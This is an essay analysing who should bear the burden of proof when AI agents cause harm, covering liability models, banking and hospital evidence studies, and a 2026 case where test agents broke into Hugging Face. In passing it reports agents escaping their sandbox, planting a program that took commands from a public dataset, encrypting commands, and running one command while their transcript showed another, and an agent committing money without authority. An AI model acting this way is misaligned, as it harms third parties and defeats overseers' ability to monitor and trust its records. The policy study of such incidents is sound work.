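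The opposite mistake happens when half of incidents do harm and the claimant has the burden. The deployer runs the same agent because doing so costs it nothing, although the agent earns $0.25m and does $0.5m of expected harm. Even with containment, the agent would cost society $0.35m, more than it earns, so nobody should run it. If the deployer had the burden, running the agent would cost it at least $0.4m, so it would leave the agent off.

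### Evidence made for a court

When few incidents do harm, the deployer in the example buys a log, and so spends on evidence instead of safety. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can make something more valuable from "mere foreknowledge", which can't. The log in the example resembles foreknowledge because it changes who pays without changing what happens. A real log can also alert a deployer in time to stop an agent, so the example probably undervalues it.

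Parchomovsky and Stein (2010), in *The Distortionary Effect of Evidence on Primary Behavior*, find the same problem throughout the law. Doctors order unnecessary and sometimes harmful tests to document their diligence. Landowners let a harmful activity continue to collect stronger evidence of the damage. A deployer with the burden of proof might similarly store far more personal data than it needs, or let a misbehaving agent keep running to see what it does. Parchomovsky and Stein acknowledge that better evidence makes trials cheaper and more accurate, and that these benefits sometimes outweigh the waste.

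Deployers may also choose the least informative record that will satisfy a court. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who can pay for a test of what they sell and decide whether to disclose the result. When the sellers choose the test, simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate. An AI deployer could similarly issue a daily certificate that its agent "stayed within policy" without listing the files it opened. Specifying what a log must contain would help, since a higher certification standard can improve the result in the model.

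### Destroying records and forging them

*Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico 2004) defines tampering broadly to include preventing a record from being made. In its main example, a manufacturer decides whether to design a safe product and later whether to destroy its test documents. Safety and destruction are substitutes because both reduce what the manufacturer expects to lose in court. Making destruction more expensive therefore makes safety more attractive.

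Sanchirico argues that a penalty for destroying documents improves safety mainly by making things worse for manufacturers that still destroy them. An unsafe design makes a manufacturer more likely to end up in that position, so the penalty makes a safe design a better choice. Persuading manufacturers to keep their documents does little for safety, because those that change their minds were close to indifferent anyway. They avoid the risk that comes with destroying documents but get worse results in court.

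Manufacturers also destroy fewer documents early on than one might fear, because they can't predict which ones will hurt them. This protection is weaker for agent logs, because a deployer that can leave logging off doesn't need to guess which entries will matter.

The deployer-burden rule removes the advantage of having no log. In the worked example, a deployer that destroys a log showing $10m of harm still owes $10m, because it can no longer exclude that harm. But the rule also makes a forged log more valuable. A deployer that could win with no evidence if the burden were on the claimant now needs evidence that its agent did nothing wrong, and a convincing fake could save it $10m. Storing the log where neither the agent nor the deployer can change it would reduce this temptation.

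### When victims have to clean up

So far, a harmless incident has cost the victim nothing. Hugging Face's rebuild shows why this is unrealistic.

Suppose that after an incident with no log, the victims spend $3m on checking and rebuilding, or $0.3m if the deployer had contained its agent. They spend nothing if a log shows no harm, and the same amount as without a log if it shows harm.

This changes the case in which a tenth of incidents do harm. Buying neither precaution now costs society $0.4m ($0.1m in harm and $0.3m in clean-up). Logging costs $0.33m in total and containment $0.34m, so logging, which looked wasteful before, is now the best choice by a small margin. A deployer with the burden of proof still chooses to log, whether or not it also has to pay for the clean-up. If the claimant has the burden, the deployer buys neither precaution, even if the law makes it pay for the clean-up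 separately. It would then expect to pay $0.3m for clean-up, slightly less than the $0.33m total it would pay with either a log or containment.

When half of incidents do harm, containment is still the best choice, at $0.38m compared with $0.8m for buying nothing. In both cases, the clean-up costs strengthen the argument for moving the burden, because they are real losses even when the agent did no harm.

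A log can save this money only if the victim gets it in time and trusts it. Hugging Face was rebuilding machines before OpenAI knew the agents were its own. A bound couldn't save the money either if the victim didn't yet know whose agent it was dealing with.

### Deployers that can't pay

A deployer can't lose more than it has. Economists use the term "judgment-proof" for a defendant with too little money to pay what it owes. Suppose the deployer has only $2m available for damages, half of incidents do harm, and there are no clean-up costs. Buying neither precaution now costs it an expected $0.2m, compared with $0.3m for logging and $0.4m for containment. It therefore buys neither, just as it would if the claimant had the burden of proof.

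With these numbers, the rule leads to containment only if the deployer can pay more than $4m. A claimant may win her case against a smaller deployer and still go uncompensated. The rule could also encourage a large company to run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with little money.

If only a tenth of incidents do harm, the deployer with $2m again buys neither, because even a log would cost it $0.22m. This is also the best choice for society when there are no clean-up costs, but the deployer makes it because it is poor, and would do the same if its agent were much more dangerous.

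Compulsory insurance could help. An insurer that might have to pay $10m has much the same reason to want containment as a wealthy deployer, and it can charge less to insure a contained agent. If the insurance were fairly priced, containment would cost the deployer $0.3m and save it $0.9m in premiums. The insurer would have to check that the containment was real, because a deployer with only $2m of its own at stake would otherwise be tempted to claim the discount without containing the agent.

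## What happened when such rules were tried

Depending on their assumptions, economists can show that the burden of proof leads a deployer to take more care, keep fewer records, or spend money on evidence that prevents no harm. Between them, studies of banks, hospitals and companies recovering from cyberattacks have found all three effects. None of these studies involved AI agents, and only the banking ones examined the burden of proof. The others examined related pressures, such as a claimant's right to see electronic records.

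### Cash machines in Britain and the United States

Soon after banks introduced cash machines, some customers said their statements showed withdrawals they had not made. They couldn't inspect the bank's system, and the bank usually had no way to tell who had been at the machine.

In the United States, when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the burden of proof was on the bank. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Ross Anderson, 1993) traces this to *Judd v. Citibank* (1980), where a New York court believed a customer over the bank's experts. Congress had already put the burden on banks in 1978, however. When British customers complained, their banks told them they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

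British bankers predicted a huge number of false claims if they had to pay whenever a customer complained. In America, according to Anderson, false claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. This is some evidence that a deployer-burden rule would not attract many weak claims. But a cash machine limits how much a customer can withdraw in a day, so a false claim was never worth much, whereas a claim that an agent had copied a company's trade secrets could be worth millions.

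Although American banks bore the losses, they spent less on security than British banks, according to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* (1994). British banks used hardware security modules, which are essentially computers in a safe that handle PINs so that the bank's programmers never see them. Most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. At least 1,000 of them processed their own transactions, but only 300 of their processing centres had installed a module by late 1990.

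American banks, which had to prove their case in disputes with customers, put cameras on cash machines in high-risk areas such as New York and Los Angeles. A photograph of the person taking the money can settle a dispute, which a security module cannot do. Anderson concluded that British banks bought security modules mainly to point to them when fighting customers' claims. If he was right, the burden of proof affected what banks bought more than how much they spent.

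The British banks also knew little about their own mistakes. They had little reason to investigate complaints, since they could win disputes without doing so, and they kept no central records that would have let them spot patterns of fraud. In June 1992 a government minister said that errors affected at most two transactions out of the three million made at cash machines each day. Pressure from a lawsuit pushed the estimate up to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson's guess was one in 10,000, which would give someone who used a machine every week for 50 years about a one-in-four chance of a problem.

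### Did the burden cause the difference?

Anderson later made a stronger claim in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), writing that banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands became careless because customers had to prove them wrong, and that epidemics of fraud followed. He wrote that American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security, but spent the money more effectively. He gave no figures for fraud or total spending in any of these countries, so the size of the difference is unclear.

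The countries also differed in other ways. In 1993 Anderson suggested that American banks lacked security modules because the modules seemed expensive or hard to install, or because IBM didn't make them. Many banks insisted on buying from IBM, which had no such module until 1990. The explanation based on the burden of proof came later. In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson recalls that the spending gap still puzzled him in 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested that British banks had grown careless because the law shielded them from losses. Varian may well be right, but he and Anderson were explaining a pattern they already knew about, and they did not test the explanation on new data.

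Anderson wasn't a neutral observer either. He was an expert witness for the claimants in the British lawsuit, in which 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2m, according to his slides *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015). He had interviewed former bank employees and criminals and analysed victims' statements, which are good sources on how frauds happen but not on how much fraud each country had. The comparison is decent evidence that banks can operate under the burden of proof, and that the burden encourages them to collect evidence that settles disputes. It is much weaker evidence that the burden reduces fraud.

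### A burden that banks could meet with a statement

British banks later adopted a code of practice that put the burden of proof on them. According to Anderson, they thought they could meet it by stating that their computers had been working and that they knew of no fraud at that time and place. They did not have to find out anything new. A Thayer-style presumption about AI agents could have the same weakness.

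Requests for records had more effect. When prosecutors accused Norma Hendy of stealing from a colleague's account, the bank said nobody could have withdrawn the money without the colleague's card and PIN. Her lawyers asked for the bank's security manuals and audit reports. The bank refused to hand them over, and the court acquitted her. A similar case against a taxi driver failed in the same way. These were criminal trials, so a bank that kept its records secret weakened the prosecution's case.

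A bank could lose evidence and still win a civil case. In *Job v. Halifax*, a customer disputed £2,100 of withdrawals. Finextra's *Court sides with Halifax in chip card clone case* reports that his card and a code that could have proved the machine had read its chip were both destroyed before he sued, and that the judge relied on printouts of log files to find for the bank. Steven Murdoch and Anderson concluded in 2014 that the world's dominant card payment system still didn't produce adequate evidence for resolving disputes, according to an abstract Schneier reprinted in *Dispute Resolution Systems for Security Protocols*.

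A dispute in Norway is a warning about claims that something "could not have" happened. Norwegian banks had spent millions on smartcards and insisted that nobody could withdraw money without the right card and PIN. Thieves stole cards from offices at the University of Trondheim, and the cards' owners were certain that nobody else knew their PINs. The limits on one card should have stopped the thief after 11,000 kroner, but the thief took 18,000. The bank refunded the extra 7,000 without explanation and refused to pay the rest. If one limit has visibly failed, a court should want good evidence that the others held.

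### Online banking in South Korea

Another comparison suggests that a company may respond to the burden of proof by shifting work onto its customers. In South Korea, a customer trying to recover money after an online theft had to show that she had not been grossly negligent. Kim and Lee (2010), in *Optimal Online Banking Security Configuration Under Burden of Proof*, observed that most Korean banking websites made customers install at least four security programs. The programs kept logs that could have helped a customer in court, but the banks gave her no easy way to read them. In their model, a bank has no reason to make it cheaper for customers to sue.

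American banks, which normally had to cover such thefts, limited transfers and provided almost no security software for customers' computers. Citibank capped some free transfers at $1,000 a day. Its highest limit was $50,000, for a type of transfer that cost $18.75. Kookmin Bank in Korea allowed $50,000 a day with its simplest security and up to $500,000 with one-time passwords.

A transfer limit is a form of containment. But these figures come from only one bank in each country, and Kim and Lee use them to illustrate a mathematical model, not to test it. The banks may have had different kinds of customers, or other reasons for their limits.

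### Hospitals and searchable records

When a patient sues an American hospital, her lawyers can ask for its records. In the past, both sides' lawyers often agreed to leave out electronic material because the rules were unclear and the searches were expensive. States then began to adopt rules that treated electronic documents more like paper ones.

In *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (2011), Miller and Tucker compared hospitals in states with and without such rules from 1994 to 2007. They found that the rules made hospitals about a third less likely to adopt electronic medical records. They reported the same figure in the 2012 journal version.

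Electronic records can reveal things that paper doesn't. In a lawsuit over surgery that left a patient quadriplegic, the focus shifted from the surgeon to the anaesthetist after a time stamp in the electronic record cast doubt on whether the anaesthetist had been there for the whole operation. Time stamps can also mislead. An Arizona radiologist opened a patient's file just before giving evidence and accidentally created an entry that made it look as if someone had modified the record.

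The effect was stronger in states with more malpractice lawsuits of the kind electronic records could support, as one would expect if hospitals feared those lawsuits. Small hospitals held back the most, which suggests that cost mattered as well as fear, because they have fewer patients over whom to spread the expense of managing records for court. Industry specialists told Miller and Tucker that computer and forensic experts add about 50% to the cost of a legal team in a malpractice case.

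Hospitals may have overestimated the danger that electronic records would hurt their defence in malpractice cases. Miller and Tucker cite an earlier survey covering 41 such cases, in which nobody reported that an automated record had hindered the defence. In a survey of Massachusetts doctors, 6.1% of those with electronic records had a history of paid malpractice claims, compared with 10.8% of those without. The difference was no longer statistically significant after researchers accounted for factors such as speciality. A press release about Miller and Tucker's study, Cision's *Malpractice litigation's effect on electronic medical records (EMR) adoption*, recommends clearer rules on which data courts will allow, so that hospitals can be more certain about the cost of lawsuits.

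The data are limited, partly because at least eight states' rules took effect only in 2006 or 2007, which left little time to observe their effects. Also, hospitals without electronic records were putting off a more detailed and more easily searched system, but they still kept paper records.

This study is the best evidence that legal exposure can reduce recording. But the rules it examined gave claimants better access to electronic records without making a hospital lose for not having them. The study supports the theoretical worry about a right to see logs without a duty to keep them. It doesn't show what would happen under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the deployer.

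### An exemption for encrypted data

A law can also reward a particular precaution. Many American states require companies to notify people whose personal data they lose, and by 2008 many of these laws exempted encrypted data. In some states, the exemption applied even if a thief also had the key.

Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied 4,325 hospitals between 2005 and 2008. The table shows what share of them used encryption before and after their state's notification law took effect. Some of the laws didn't apply to hospitals, so Miller and Tucker could check whether the exemption itself was responsible for any change.

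| State notification law | Hospitals using encryption before | Hospitals using encryption after |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to hospitals, with a blanket exemption | 38% | 52% |
| Applies to hospitals, no blanket exemption | 50% | 54% |
| Does not apply to hospitals, with a blanket exemption | 47% | 54% |
| Does not apply to hospitals, no blanket exemption | 50% | 58% |

Encryption spread much faster with the exemption only where the law applied to hospitals. Miller and Tucker estimate that the exemption raised the share of hospitals using encryption by 11 percentage points, after allowing for other differences between them. The hospitals in the first row started furthest behind, so some of their increase may have been catching up.

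Publicised losses of patient data did not fall. A hospital had about a 1.9% chance of one each year, and Miller and Tucker's main estimate is that encryption raised this by 1.5 percentage points. Since hospitals used encryption in about half of the observations, that would mean encryption more than doubled the risk, which is hard to believe. A simpler analysis put the increase at 0.4 points. The safest reading is that they found no sign of a reduction.

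Encryption doesn't stop an employee with a password from stealing records, and it fails if someone leaves the password with the computer. In August 2006 a thief took a laptop from a nurse's vehicle. The laptop contained details of 28,400 patients of Troy Beaumont Hospital, and the nurse had kept the username and password with it. Miller and Tucker speculate that staff may become careless when they think their data is safe.

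The study counted publicised losses, not the harm they caused. A stolen laptop with properly encrypted files counted the same as one that anyone could read, so encryption may have protected many patients without reducing the count. The hospital survey also recorded only whether a hospital used encryption, not how much of its data was encrypted. Even so, hospitals seem to have bought the encryption that the exemption rewarded without fixing other weaknesses. A deployer might similarly put its agent in a sandbox to qualify for an exemption, but leave a working administrator password inside.

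Miller and Tucker found no clear effect of the notification laws themselves on publicised losses. However, a notification law can cause more losses to be publicised, which could hide a real fall in their number. Their data end before HIPAA required hospitals to send breach notices, so they can't show whether HIPAA's later presumption of a breach worked.

Anderson noticed that notification laws also attracted insurers, because a company that has to write to five million customers after losing their data faces a large cost.

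### Reports that companies avoid writing

Insurers don't always encourage better records. American companies often have their lawyers direct the investigation of a cyberattack, hoping legal privilege will keep the findings out of court. Privilege protects certain communications between a client and its lawyers, and can extend to work others do for those lawyers.

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers and specialists in security, risk and insurance, and found that fear of lawsuits leads companies to avoid written incident reports. Lawyers also influence risk assessments before an incident. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers said they tried to prevent assessments that flagged glaring vulnerabilities, for example in red.

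The same researchers and Rainer Böhme drew on 69 expert interviews, data on commercial relationships and an online workshop for a companion study, *Lessons Lost* (Woods et al., 2023). It describes how cyber insurers send work to a small group of investigation firms and bring in lawyers to direct them. The lawyers often advise investigators not to produce a formal report. An insurer that wants deployers to contain their agents might still prefer an investigation that leaves little in writing.

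Interviews can show why companies do this, but not how often they do it or how many later attacks a written report would have prevented. The studies also lack a comparison group of similar companies that didn't fear lawsuits. They are still good evidence that exposure to litigation can discourage people from writing down what they have learned. That is a different problem from failing to keep logs, since a claimant might obtain millions of log entries without any explanation of what they mean.

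If the deployer had the burden of proof, it would need to explain its logs to win. That would give it a reason to commission a report on them, but also to keep a bad report private. It might hire one investigator privately, and pay for a second, public investigation only if the first found nothing serious. A court could still hold the deployer liable for what it failed to rule out, but other companies wouldn't learn from its mistakes.

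### Why AI deployers might react differently

Hospitals could avoid creating electronic records by putting off an expensive new system. A deployer can often stop creating logs by changing a setting, so it could respond faster than a hospital to a rule that made logs either risky or useful to have.

However, companies have their own reasons to record what agents do. Anthropic kept the transcripts it searched in the summer of 2026, although no deployer-burden rule required it to. Developers use these records to find faults and improve their models. They have less reason to keep details that matter mainly to outsiders, such as the times of individual actions, which OpenAI's transcripts lacked.

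## The argument for putting the burden on deployers, premise by premise

A company that records only what it needs for itself will leave gaps in what outsiders need. The deployer-burden rule would make it pay for those gaps. The argument for the rule has five premises:

1. The deployer has the evidence of what its agent did, or could have created it most cheaply.
2. Letting the affected person see that evidence does not cure the imbalance.
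3. The deployer caused the remaining uncertainty by choosing the agent's permissions and deciding which records to keep.
4. Somebody has to pay for not knowing, and without the rule it is the person who may have been harmed.
5. Making the deployer pay leads to better containment.

Therefore, after an incident, the deployer should have to show which harmful actions its agent could not have taken, and be treated as if the agent had taken the rest.

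Different authors defend different parts of this argument. An expert group advising the European Commission made nearly all of it in 2019. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes the group's proposal that when a log is missing, or the victim can't get reasonable access to it, a court should presume whatever the log would have proved. The defendant could rebut the presumption.

### 1. The deployer has the evidence or could have made it

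*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic study of agents that act for people online, suggests giving responsibility to whoever can best prevent, monitor or control a risk. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) applies similar reasoning to training data. Only the developer knows what its model was trained on, so the paper proposes that the developer both produce the evidence and persuade the court.

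The paper compares this with patents on manufacturing processes, because a patent owner can't see inside a rival's factory. If an American court finds it substantially likely that the rival used the patented process, and also finds that the owner made a reasonable effort to find out and failed, the rival has to prove that it used a different process. The precedent is useful, but the patent owner needs more evidence at the start than a customer has when they know only that an agent misbehaved.

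The Hugging Face intrusion is an awkward case for the premise, because the victim did much of the reconstruction. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and Hugging Face deciphered most of them, according to the timeline that Schneier reprints. Hugging Face reports that it had to use a model on its own machines, because the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and had blocked its requests. It also reported that the address of OpenAI's package service had turned up in its investigation, which helped OpenAI connect that investigation to its own.

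Some evidence can exist only on the victim's side. OpenAI describes a program that an agent planted on Hugging Face's machines. The program checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds, ran them and uploaded the results. OpenAI's network records might show its agents visiting that dataset, but Hugging Face's logs were the only independent record of what the program did on each machine.

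A deployer that rents its agent may also lack access to the model's reasoning. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes deciding lawsuits over agents mainly from a complete, timestamped trace of instructions, tool calls, reasoning and changes to the system. A hospital that rents a booking agent is unlikely to have the whole trace.

The deployer could still have recorded which patient files the agent opened, far more easily than any patient could. The premise therefore holds well for harm inside the deployer's own systems. It is weaker when an agent breaks into a stranger's systems, because each side then has part of the evidence.

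### 2. Seeing the evidence is not enough

In *Schaffer v. Weast*, Justice O'Connor thought that parents with access to the school's records didn't also need the burden of proof shifted to the school. The same may be true after an agent incident if a complete log exists.

METR wants independent investigators to get much more than documents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved, reconstruct the incident from complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data. A court is unlikely to order all this over one patient's file. But the patient doesn't need most of it, because it would help explain why an agent misbehaved and she only needs to know whether the agent opened her file.

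If a complete log showed that the agent never opened the file, the hospital would win whichever side had the burden of proof. Who has the burden matters when the log has gaps, which disclosure can't fill.

Someone also has to establish that a log is complete. METR found that OpenAI's agents had worked out how to run one command while their transcript showed another. A patient could read such a transcript in full without noticing anything wrong. The deployer is more likely to catch the substitution because it can compare the transcript with its other records.

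### 3. The deployer caused the uncertainty

Porat and Stein (1997), in *Liability for Uncertainty*, argue that evidential damage (wrongly making someone's claim harder to prove) deprives the claimant of information she was entitled to and lowers the amount she can settle for. On their account, a defendant can cause this damage without destroying any evidence, because it depends on which conclusions the court can still draw. Giving an agent a credential for every customer record when the task needs only one record could therefore count as evidential damage.

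Stein (Petrie-Flom Center, 2014) discusses an American court that refused to make a patient prove that a later doctor would have acted on a correct diagnosis. He thinks the ruling comes very close to recognising evidential damage, presumably because the defendant's mistake was the reason nobody could know what the later doctor would have done.

OpenAI made several choices that contributed to what happened in July. It gave many test runs the same credential for its package service. After the alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the security test didn't have to stop. The test also seems to have included impossible tasks. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among them.

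OpenAI did not choose the unknown flaws in the package software. But when it resumed testing on 7 July, it had already seen its agents find and exploit one. It therefore had good reason to expect another, even though it couldn't have known where.

A hospital whose booking agent escapes through a flaw in a vendor's software has a better excuse. It may also have had little choice about logging if the product it rented couldn't keep a proper log. The EU expert group put the duty to build in logging on producers. Devillier, a member of the group, explains in the slides *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that this also helps operators meet their own duty of care.

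Several companies can be responsible for an agent's permissions too. *Acting with AI* describes a case in which a user asked an agent for help with networking at Davos and the agent agreed to pay for a sponsorship. Under the paper's approach, if the agent could commit money without a spending cap or a confirmation step, the developer, the tool's provider or the deployer might be liable. The premise that the deployer caused the uncertainty is therefore often only partly true, and a court would have to look at who set which limit.

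### 4. Somebody has to pay for not knowing

TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, says in its own publication that those who build and operate agents lose nothing when the record is missing, while the people affected bear the whole loss. This exaggerates, since OpenAI had to investigate and rebuild its own systems. But it fairly describes the position of the customer with an 18% chance that an agent opened her file, because she normally gets nothing.

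A jury could also leave part of the cost with a victim who can prove her case. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors assigned 15% of the blame for an AI system's harm to the system itself. Software can't pay damages, so the deployer, the user or the victim has to absorb that share. If the deployer absorbed all of it, its share would rise from 40% to 55%.

Insurance is one alternative to the rule, and *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy it or post a bond. But an insurance policy normally pays what the insured legally owes. If the deployer owes nothing to a customer who can't prove that the agent opened her file, neither does its insurer. She could buy her own policy, but then she would be paying for the deployer's missing log.

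The two sides could also share the cost. *All-or-Nothing, or Something* (2021) compares the ordinary civil standard with proportional liability, under which a claimant with an 18% chance would recover 18% of her loss. According to Versa's *Carmel Haifa Hospital v. Malul (summary)*, one opinion in the Israeli case would allow proportional liability when a hospital was certainly negligent but nobody can tell whether its negligence caused the harm.

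Proportional liability is a serious alternative to the deployer-burden rule because it doesn't require anyone to know what happened. But the court still has to estimate the probability that the agent caused the harm, which is hardest when the deployer kept no log.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users by tracing how their choices shaped what the AI did. This could help a court decide whether the hospital or the provider should pay, but the court would still need evidence of what the AI did. Victims now bear the cost of missing evidence, which is a good reason to move some of that cost but doesn't show that the deployer should bear all of it.

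### 5. The rule improves containment

In theory, the rule can lead a deployer to buy containment it would otherwise skip. But field studies of similar pressures found clearer effects on what organisations recorded than on how much harm they caused.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the liability rule determines whether a record helps or hurts the person who keeps it. If claimants have to prove carelessness, a company's record of studying a danger and going ahead anyway may be their best evidence. A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* gives this as a reason to hold companies liable without fault. The deployer-burden rule goes further, because a deployer with no evidence loses.

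The deployer-burden rule might also discourage useful agents. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that companies should be responsible for their AI agents as they are for human ones, and warns that many current uses of agents may then not make commercial sense. But an employer normally pays only for what an employee did, not for everything the employee's access made possible. The rule could therefore end more uses than Schneier's approach would, including some worthwhile ones.

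### Nobody can exclude everything

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face. If they are right, the deployer of a very capable agent can never be certain what the agent could not have done. After an escape, any company that had an unexplained break-in that week could demand that the deployer pay for it.

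A workable rule would therefore have to accept less than certainty. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective because no single control is fully reliable. If two controls each fail 2% of the time, independently of each other, both fail together 0.04% of the time. A court could reasonably treat that as enough to exclude an action if the deployer can show that the controls were independent.

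A deployer can also rule out harm one system at a time. An agent that escaped from its sandbox may have been able to reach millions of websites, but a particular website's records might show no requests from the agent. Deployers of the most capable agents would still have trouble ruling out much. It seems reasonable for an agent that is harder to contain to cost more to run, but less reasonable for its deployer to pay for every unexplained break-in.

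### Paying for harm that never happened

The law sometimes makes people pay without proof of a loss. *The Uninjured Plaintiff* (2020) gives the example of trespass, where a landowner can sue even if the intrusion did the land some good. But she has to show that someone entered, and she usually receives only a small sum if there was no damage.

LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI, has published a proposal for punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. The deployer or developer would pay for more than the harm it did, because nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe. This proposal, too, works only if someone can prove a harm.

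The deployer-burden rule requires no proof of an intrusion into the customer's file or of a loss. Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, help show why that is troubling. Each has 40,000 customers and runs the same support agent, with a credential that opens every customer record. One night both agents ignore their instructions and search their companies' internal documents, but neither opens a customer record. Alder's database logs every read, so Alder can prove that its agent opened none. Birch had switched off the same log to save $5,000 a year.

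If a stolen record costs its owner $1,000, then under a rule that accepts logs as evidence, Alder pays nothing and Birch pays $40m. Under a stricter rule that accepts only proof of what an agent could not have done, each pays $40m. Charging Alder $40m is very hard to defend, because Alder can show that its customers lost nothing.

It is harder to say what Birch should pay. Its customers lost nothing either, so $40m would be a windfall for them. Even Porat and Stein don't argue for awarding damages to people who lost nothing. They answer the worry about a flood of lawsuits by pointing out that a claim for lost evidence would always accompany a claim for some other actionable damage.

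On the other side, Birch was lucky. Stein argues in *Of Two Wrongs That Make a Right* that only the information a defendant had before it acted matters for deterrence. When Birch switched off the log, it couldn't have known that its agent would leave the customers' records alone, but it could have known that 40,000 people would have no way to find out if anything went wrong.

But the same reasoning counts against the $40m. Before that night, the two agents were equally dangerous, since a log doesn't stop an agent from opening a record. Birch differed from Alder only in how much uncertainty it was prepared to leave. A fair charge would cover the customers' costs from that uncertainty, such as checking accounts and replacing cards. At $10 per customer, this comes to $400,000, so the $5,000 log is worth buying if the chance of an incident is above 1.25% a year.

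A court can't tell that Birch's agent was harmless. Suppose a third company, Cedar, also kept no log, and its agent opened all 40,000 records. To the court, the two cases look the same. If both companies pay $400,000, Cedar avoids paying for almost all the harm it caused. If both pay $40m, Birch pays for thefts that never happened. If one unlogged incident in ten is like Cedar's, charging each company $4m would match the total harm, but Birch would still pay too much and Cedar too little.

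Treating Alder and Birch differently is fair because Birch chose to leave its customers unable to find out. The full $40m is justified only if letting companies like Cedar escape is much worse than overcharging companies like Birch. If Birch had kept a log and lost it in a fire, even the $400,000 would be hard to justify as a response to anything it did wrong.

### Private data and small deployers

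The EU expert group wanted any duty to keep logs to take account of "the rights of others". If an agent answers messages for a counselling service, complete transcripts would include what clients wrote. Even a list of the files it opened could reveal that someone is a client. Intruders may also read the logs, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached some of Hugging Face's records of search queries.

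Better containment reduces this problem. If the agent can open only the messages of the client it is helping, the service can rule out harm to everyone else without recording their messages. Privacy is therefore a strong objection to a rule that requires complete recording, but a much weaker one to a rule that lets deployers rely on containment instead. But some agents need broad access. An agent that looks for billing errors across a hospital has to open thousands of records, and patients have an interest both in having a log of what it opened and in keeping that log small.

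*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little or no technical expertise should carry the risks of AI. A dentist who rents a booking agent, for example, can't test its sandbox or judge whether its log is complete.

The dentist's agent may be easy to contain, though, if it needs access to only one calendar. The dentist mainly needs the provider to build that limit properly and supply evidence that it worked. Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model should share it if their choices contributed to the harm. On that view, the provider would be responsible if the limit failed, and the dentist would be responsible for giving the agent an administrator's password. *Delegation Rights* would also make providers responsible for failing to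 keep required logs.

### Fewer reports

The rule can apply only after someone learns of an incident, and often only the deployer knows. Services Australia learned about the agent in its Medicare portal because OpenAI sent an email.

Suppose a deployer that reports an incident has to pay L. If it stays silent, there is a probability d that someone finds out, and it then pays L plus a penalty P for hiding the incident. Reporting is cheaper only when d(L + P) is greater than L, which means when

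P > L(1 − d) / d

If a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered and the deployer would owe $10m for it, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed $40m, on top of the $10m, to remove the financial incentive to hide it. If the deployer would owe only $1m, the penalty has to exceed $4m. A rule that makes deployers pay more after an incident therefore needs heavier penalties for hiding one.

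Companies already have reasons to be careful about what they reveal. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, but it still published a long report and gave METR access. Even without a rule putting the burden of proof on deployers, METR was worried about discouraging companies from offering such access.

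The rule could also make victims less willing to share evidence. In a comment on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one reader suggests that firms like Hugging Face avoid suing over clean-up costs because being cooperative encourages others to share information with them. If OpenAI had been liable for everything it couldn't exclude, each log Hugging Face handed over might have reduced what OpenAI owed it. Hugging Face would then have had a financial reason to withhold the evidence that made the best public account possible.

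The deployer's incentive to investigate thoroughly helps only if the incident becomes public, so the disincentive to report incidents is a more serious practical problem than the cost of keeping logs.

### Would strict liability be simpler?

Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that companies should be strictly liable for harm from advanced AI, meaning liable even if they weren't careless, because some risk remains whatever precautions they take. American courts apply the same rule to blasting with dynamite. Hawthorne similarly asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

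This would spare courts from deciding how good a sandbox should have been in July 2026. It would also avoid complicated rules of evidence. A study for the European Parliament (2020) criticised the EU expert group for relying more on evidentiary rules than on substantive ones, such as those on who pays for which harm.

But a claimant under strict liability still has to show that she suffered harm and that the agent caused it:

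| Question | Negligence | Strict liability | Strict liability with the deployer-burden rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the deployer careless? | Claimant must prove it | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter |
| Did the agent open her file? | Claimant must prove it | Claimant must prove it | Deployer must exclude it |
| How much did she lose? | Claimant must prove it | Claimant must prove it | Claimant must prove it, unless the rule also presumes a loss |

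When blasting sends a rock through a roof, the homeowner can see the hole and usually knows where the rock came from. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied strict liability to activities that risk physical harm. An agent that reads a file leaves no visible damage, so the customer with an 18% chance would lose under strict liability, just as she does under negligence.

Strict liability would work better for Hugging Face, which could add up what it spent on rebuilding and knew that OpenAI's agents had broken in. Commenters on the forum post disagreed about whether Hugging Face had a claim. One thought it hadn't been meaningfully harmed, while another thought it could sue for the cost of cleaning up.

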